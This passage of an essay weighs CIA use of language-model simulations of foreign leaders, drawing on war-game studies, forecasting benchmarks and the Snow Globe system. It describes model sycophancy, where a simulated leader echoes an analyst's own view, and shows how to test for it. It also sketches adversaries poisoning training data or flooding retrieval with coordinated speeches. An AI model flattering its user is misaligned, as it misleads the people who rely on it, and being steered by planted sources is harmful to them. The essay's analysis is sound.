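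Each model in the games also had to forecast its opponent's actions. On a ladder of actions that goes up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The largest errors came when an opponent departed from its earlier behavior. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini forecast a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini had based its forecast partly on GPT-5.2's record of not doing what it signalled. A forecaster who relied on the base rate of GPT-5.2's past behavior would have made the same mistake.

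Payne's leaders were invented, so nobody can say whether their choices were realistic. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with real people. Students at American universities had played countries and organisations in crises involving the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The researchers gave the same briefings and options to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

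The fall in agreement between rounds may be smaller than it looks, because the wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, and the second-round figures come entirely from the harder scenarios. The models were also compared with students, and a model that disagrees with a student may still be right about a president. The models' justifications may be more telling. They all stressed stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, yet the actions the models chose became more severe from one round to the next.

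A model's tendencies can also depend on the country involved. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes a test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, with 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some models favoured escalation much more than others. All of them were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, which CSIS attributes to the training data. If the same pattern affects role-play, a simulated Russian president would be milder than a simulated American one in an identical crisis. But the test measured what models recommend, which may differ from what they would predict. The summary does not list model versions and seems to date from early 2025, so the models are old.

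These studies found biases in different directions. Models made fictional characters more cautious than their personas, while the simulated leaders in Payne's games refused every concession. So an analyst can't correct a simulation by assuming that the real leader is always a bit more aggressive. The CIA would have to measure the tendencies of the model it uses, and do so again whenever it switches models. Payne's models and most of the others already have successors, which may behave differently.

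### Playing the leader or forecasting him

An analyst can ask a model how likely a president is to attack by March, given everything known, instead of asking it to play the president. The model can then use base rates, troop movements and other evidence that the president would deny or never mention. It also gives a probability that the analyst can score later.

General AI forecasters have become very good at this kind of question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than the best ten. In July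 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different benchmark, which compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be judged against each other on the same questions. Many of the Metaculus questions are about things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so a tie across all of them does not show that the forecasters would tie at predicting the decisions of secretive leaders.

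In early 2025 Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl. The professionals put the probability at 78%, partly because he had gone in the two previous years. The AI systems put it at 20%, partly because no public report indicated that he planned to go. He did not attend, which gave the professionals a Brier score of 0.61 and the AI systems 0.04. One question can't show which group forecasts better, but in this case current information was a better guide than past behaviour. A simulation of Musk built from his old posts might well have predicted that he would go.

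No published study seems to have compared the two approaches directly for political leaders. The closest, *Prompting for Policy* (2025), found that adding a detailed persona to GPT-4o's prompt did not improve its forecasts of economic figures. The average errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). This is only weak evidence about simulated leaders, because the personas described the forecaster and the model was predicting economic figures rather than a person's behaviour. Kinzinger and Hartmann report a more relevant finding, that giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals in Psych-201, a large collection of data from behavioural experiments.

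Earlier studies tested how well people make such predictions. Experts often advise negotiators to consider the other side's point of view, and *Role Thinking* tested this advice on nine real conflicts. Naval postgraduate students who thought through each party's view picked the actual decision 31% of the time, and less experienced students 33%. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the roles with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. J. Scott Armstrong told Knowledge at Wharton that in an earlier set of five conflicts, 21 game theorists were right on 28% of decisions, and students acting out the roles on 61%.

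The gain seems to have come from the students' interaction, because imagining the other side's view hardly helped. If models work the same way, having several simulated leaders bargain with each other would probably predict better than having one simulated president answer an analyst's questions, which is more like imagining the other side's view. But models may well work differently, because the students had human reactions, whereas several simulated leaders running on one model would all share its tendencies.

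## Arguments for and against using simulated leaders

Analysts already have to imagine how a foreign president would react. Supporters of simulated leaders can argue that a simulation lets analysts do this with little effort and as often as necessary, and gives colleagues something definite to challenge. Supporters can also argue that a simulation only has to give the analyst ideas, which it can do even when it is wrong about the president. The objections are mostly about the other effects of using one.

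### The case for use

Imagining the other side is an established technique. A summary of *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual, includes "red team analysis", in which analysts take an adversary's point of view to judge what he can do and what he intends. Doing this well requires people who know the leader and the country, and there may be very few of them. A simulated leader is available at any hour, and a junior analyst can challenge its answers without offending a senior colleague.

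Officials could also use a simulated leader to rehearse. In the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, Gerald McMahon suggested in 2024 that they could practise a high-stakes negotiation against an avatar made from their counterpart's statements, videos and even phone calls. This could help an official prepare arguments even if the avatar is a poor likeness, but the rehearsal would do harm if the avatar accepted an offer that the real counterpart would reject.

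An early experiment offers some support for the claim that simulations can give analysts ideas. In *What ChatGPT Can and Can’t Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) had GPT-4 play an invented American extremist whom police had surrounded at a public event. Its first answer was shallow. When the researchers added that an officer and a dog were nearby, it gave a more specific answer that considered whether the dog was a police dog or a pet. The researchers thought an expert would have created a richer character, but that the answers could still stimulate an analyst's thinking. They did not test this on analysts, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

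A simulation used only to prompt ideas still has to be somewhat accurate, though less so than one used to predict a leader's decision. Without a simulated leader, an analyst could ask an ordinary chatbot for twenty ways a president might respond. Adding the president's name, speeches and profile is worth the trouble only if it brings the ideas closer to the ones he would really consider.

### Snow Globe

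The most detailed public account of CIA staff working with simulated characters appeared in the agency's journal, Studies in Intelligence, in December 2025. It describes Snow Globe, a system that uses language models to play war games. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that the CIA helped to found, built it and ran the games with a team from the agency's digital directorate. The views in the article are those of its five authors, who come from In-Q-Tel and the CIA, and not those of the CIA itself. The article does not link Snow Globe to the leader chatbot.

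Most earlier automated war games gave players a fixed list of moves. In Snow Globe, players can describe any action, and a language model determines what happens next. Models can also play allies and adversaries, advise the human players, or play the whole game repeatedly without people.

The team tried personas of historical foreign leaders, based on public information from sites such as Wikipedia about their politics, leadership style and decision-making. Across several experiments, adding personas of various kinds could significantly change the course of a game. The article does not name the leaders or compare their simulated choices with their real ones. In-Q-Tel has connected Snow Globe to a dataset of 496 historical crises, which could be used for such a comparison, but the models' training data probably includes the outcomes of many of those crises.

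The joint game in April 2025 had six human players, each with an AI assistant. An earlier trial used Mistral 7B, a small model whose knowledge ended in 2022. Some players were frustrated that it could not look up current events, and the supposedly personalised assistants behaved surprisingly alike. For the April game, the team switched to the much larger GPT-4o and let players choose from six ready-made assistants, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor, a Tactician and a Strategist. These assistants were advisers with different temperaments and did not represent leaders.

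Three quarters of the players who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. This is direct but very limited evidence that a model playing a character can prompt ideas. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three quarters of six is not a whole number and the average rating of 4.25 out of 5 also fits four answers. The article reports no comparison with players who had no assistant and no assessment of the new ideas' quality.

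### Trust in a fluent answer

Analysts may trust a guess more when they hear it from a simulated leader than when they read it in a written profile. For example, if a profile includes the judgment that a president "probably distrusts his generals", a simulation based on it might reply, "I don't trust my generals". The reply contains the same guess, but it omits the "probably" and sounds like testimony.

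The April game gives some reason for concern. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but the game used fictionalised countries, so some of what the assistants said could not be checked against facts. Only one of the six players explicitly asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. That player also had by far the most experience of writing prompts. The team took this as a sign that training will change how officers use such tools, which may be true, but they are generalising from one person.

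The team also argued that hallucination is useful in war games, because a model has to mix real facts with the fictional world and invent events that nobody planned. This makes sense for a game, but an analyst studying a real president has to separate the invented details from the facts when both are written in the same confident tone.

Supporters can reply that intelligence analysts are unusually well prepared to question a simulation's answers, since they spend their careers reading reports from people who may be lying. The tool could also show three conflicting answers from the same simulated president side by side, which would make it hard to mistake any of them for the real president's view.

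### The analyst's own assumptions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user seems to believe. Suppose an analyst thinks a president is bluffing and asks the simulation, "You don't really want a war, do you?" A sycophantic model may answer, "No, I only want respect." The analyst may then take this as confirmation, even though the model only repeated the analyst's own opinion.

A sycophantic simulation could reinforce an old problem called mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a foreign leader reasons as the analyst would. An analyst who would never start a war over a small island may phrase every question as if the president wouldn't either. The simulation would then repeat that assumption in the president's voice, making it harder for the analyst to recognise it as their own.

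The model may add its own assumptions. In Snow Globe tests, Mistral 7B often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this did not suit the persona. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Both models are old, but the newer ones described in the previous section also had their own tendencies.

Some experimental evidence shows that the text around a question can change a model's answer. In the European Parliament study, opposing speeches made one model, though not another, support far fewer proposals. The study tested the effect of speeches, not a model's tendency to agree with its user, but an analyst's leading question is also part of the prompt and could influence the answer too.

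Sycophancy is fairly easy to test for. An analyst can ask the same question in two separate conversations, once as someone who expects an attack and once as someone who doesn't. If the simulated president agrees with the analyst both times, neither answer is informative. This test is harder to run on human colleagues, who may also tell a superior what he wants to hear, because they will remember the first conversation.

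The CIA could also instruct the tool to disagree. Coulthart and colleagues asked GPT-4 to criticise the Iran section of the American intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment. GPT-4 pointed out vague passages and suggested adding a timeline for a possible nuclear weapon. These comments are useful, but they are closer to an editor's than to those of someone who thinks the assessment is wrong about Iran. Mirror-imaging is also harder to test for than sycophancy, because analysts who share an assumption will not think to vary it.

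### Answers without sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the main rules for their written analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider plausible alternatives. They must also explain how uncertain they are, using terms with fixed meanings, such as "unlikely" for a probability of 20% to 45% and "likely" for 55% to 80%.

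An answer given in character meets none of these requirements. If a simulated president says "I will never accept foreign inspectors", the words may come from a speech the real president gave last year, from a general impression of such leaders in the training data, or from chance. *Show Your Work*, a guide to the companion rule Directive 206, explains that the rule requires a citation whenever a judgement depends on a particular source. The analyst could cite the speech, but would then not need to cite the simulation.

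A writer can cite a model honestly. The Snow Globe article took its definition of human-AI teaming from GPT-4o, and an endnote gives the model's name and the date. That may be enough for a definition, but a similar note on a claim about what a president intends would show readers where the claim came from without giving them a reason to believe it.

The best reply is that the standards govern finished reports, and an analyst may get an idea from anywhere. If a simulation suggests that a president fears a coup, and the analyst then finds evidence that the president has moved his guards, the report can cite that evidence. This works as long as the analyst actually looks for evidence. But ODNI also requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and after a week of conversations with a simulated president, an analyst may find it hard to remember which beliefs came from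 the simulation.

One could also object to the standards themselves. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that they were designed for a world where information was scarce and secret, and warns that following them can become a bureaucratic performance. But readers have more reason to ask where a claim came from when text is plentiful and machines write much of it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes a more useful proposal, suggesting that AI tools could record each step of an analyst's work in a searchable log. A reviewer could then see when an idea first came from a simulation and what the analyst did to check it.

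### Manipulation of the public record

A foreign government that expects the CIA to simulate its leader has a reason to interfere with the data used to build the simulation. Coulthart and colleagues warned that adversaries could "poison" a model by corrupting its training data in ways that are hard to detect. McMahon expects leaders to restrict access to information about themselves or to add noise to it. Neither article gives an example of a leader doing so.

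To poison the training data, a government would have to plant text months in advance without knowing how it would affect the model. Retrieval looks easier to exploit, because the program may select documents without accounting for why they were published. If a government wants to appear ready to fight over an island, it can have a dozen officials say so in slightly different words, and the program will find all twelve speeches. A human analyst might notice that they all date from the same week and suspect coordination.

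Leaders have always tried to mislead foreign analysts, however, and doing so in public is risky because other audiences hear the same signals. A president who pretends to be weak to fool the CIA also looks weak to his own generals. The builders could also run the simulation with and without the leader's most recent speeches. If leaving out one month of material changes the simulated leader's answer from "I will attack" to "I will wait", the analyst knows to examine that month's documents more closely.

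McMahon also suggests that if simulations became good at predicting leaders, the leaders might start doing unexpected things to defeat them, even if this somewhat hurt their own interests. This would be harder to deal with, and the better the simulations worked, the more reason leaders would have to do it. But they would have to know or suspect that the simulations were good, so an agency with an accurate one would benefit from keeping quiet about it.

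### Errors in a crisis

A wrong answer can do more harm the more widely it spreads. If only one analyst has seen it, colleagues and editors still have a chance to catch it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues that policymakers are already beginning to interact with intelligence through AI platforms, and gives Osiris as its example. No report says that any policymaker can use the leader chatbot, but an official who had to deal with a foreign president at short notice would probably want to.

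*AI and Expertise*, a 2026 essay in the CIA's journal, helps explain the danger of using simulated leaders, though it does not represent agency policy. In it, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as something decision-makers delegate because they cannot attend another government's meetings themselves. If an analyst then hands part of the work to a simulation, the decision-maker depends on a second delegation that he may not know about.

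In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in naval intelligence, argues that platforms that reward speed and easy reading can make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, though these pressures rarely cause an immediate error. A simulated leader could easily have this effect. Its predictions might be right for months because the real leader keeps acting as usual, and analysts would come to trust it. In the crisis simulations described earlier, the models' largest forecasting errors came when an opponent departed from past behaviour, which is when a government most needs a warning.

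On the other hand, people who are short of time also make mistakes, and the right specialist may be unavailable. If a simulated president responds to a naval exercise as if it were the start of an invasion, officials might realize that they should explain the exercise to the real one. The CIA could get much of this benefit by running the simulations in quiet periods and having specialists check the results. Officials would then have a short list of checked reactions to read during a crisis. The agency's early research for the Camp David profiles had a similar benefit.

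### Simulations of American politicians

Other governments can build the same kind of tool. In July 2026, Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, claimed that the Chinese government was deploying "digital twins" of every member of Congress. In *Has China cloned your congressman?*, Garely noted that Cammack had offered no evidence but argued that China could easily do it. He pointed to the digital twins that Helm and colleagues had made from members' public posts.

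The Cipher Brief (2025) reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had found a Chinese company, GoLaxy, using AI to build psychological profiles of 117 members of Congress and 2,000 American "thought leaders". GoLaxy can use the profiles to tailor propaganda. Cammack may have had this in mind, but the profiles cover only about a fifth of Congress, and officials may not be able to talk to them as they could to a simulated leader.

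Garely argues that a political twin does not have to be right all the time, because even a slight advantage in predicting a politician is useful. This is more convincing for propaganda than for predicting a war. If tailoring messages raised their success rate from 10% to 12%, sending 1,000 of them would produce 20 more successes. The same improvement would hardly help a government making a single decision about whether to prepare for an invasion. Garely also suggests that intelligence services could use twins to test which blackmail threats might work, and there too the operator could easily try many versions.

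Politicians in open societies are easier to simulate because they leave a much fuller public record. A Chinese simulation of an American senator could therefore be more accurate than an American simulation of Xi Jinping, even if both used the same model. This gives American officials a reason to take such tools seriously, but it doesn't make the CIA's simulations more accurate.

### Practices that would answer the objections

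Recording predictions before the event would be the most useful practice. An analyst would write down the base rate and a personal estimate, talk to the simulation, then write down its answer and a second estimate. If the analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 40% to 70% and no attack comes, the conversation made the forecast worse. Over many cases, these records would show whether the simulation predicts better than the base rate. They would also test the claim that the simulation only needs to prompt ideas, by showing whether analysts' estimates improve even if its answers are often wrong.

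ODNI requires analysts to state likelihoods clearly, which helps make it possible to check their predictions against outcomes. It also requires every agency to review its reports against ODNI's standards, but the directive does not call for comparing the stated probabilities with what later happened. The CIA has not said whether it records predictions from simulated leaders or compares them with base rates.

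Asking several models the same question would help show whether an answer reflects the president or the model playing him. If one model's president attacks and another's negotiates, the difference comes from the models or from chance. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models learned from much of the same text. The CIA is known to use several commercial models in Osiris, but it is not known to compare their answers in this way. The Snow Globe team tried more than one model, which is how it noticed Mistral's preference for diplomacy.

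Links to evidence and clear labelling of speculation are the practices with the firmest official backing. The directive requires both in substance, since finished reports must identify their sources and separate intelligence from assumptions. Agency heads must make sure their analysts comply and must report on their reviews every year. These rules would apply to any report that used a simulated leader's answer, but they do not clearly cover the conversation with the simulation.

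An analyst can quickly copy a striking answer into an email without the on-screen warning. The tool could prevent this by beginning each answer with the words "A language model playing the president replied" and ending it with a list of the documents it used.
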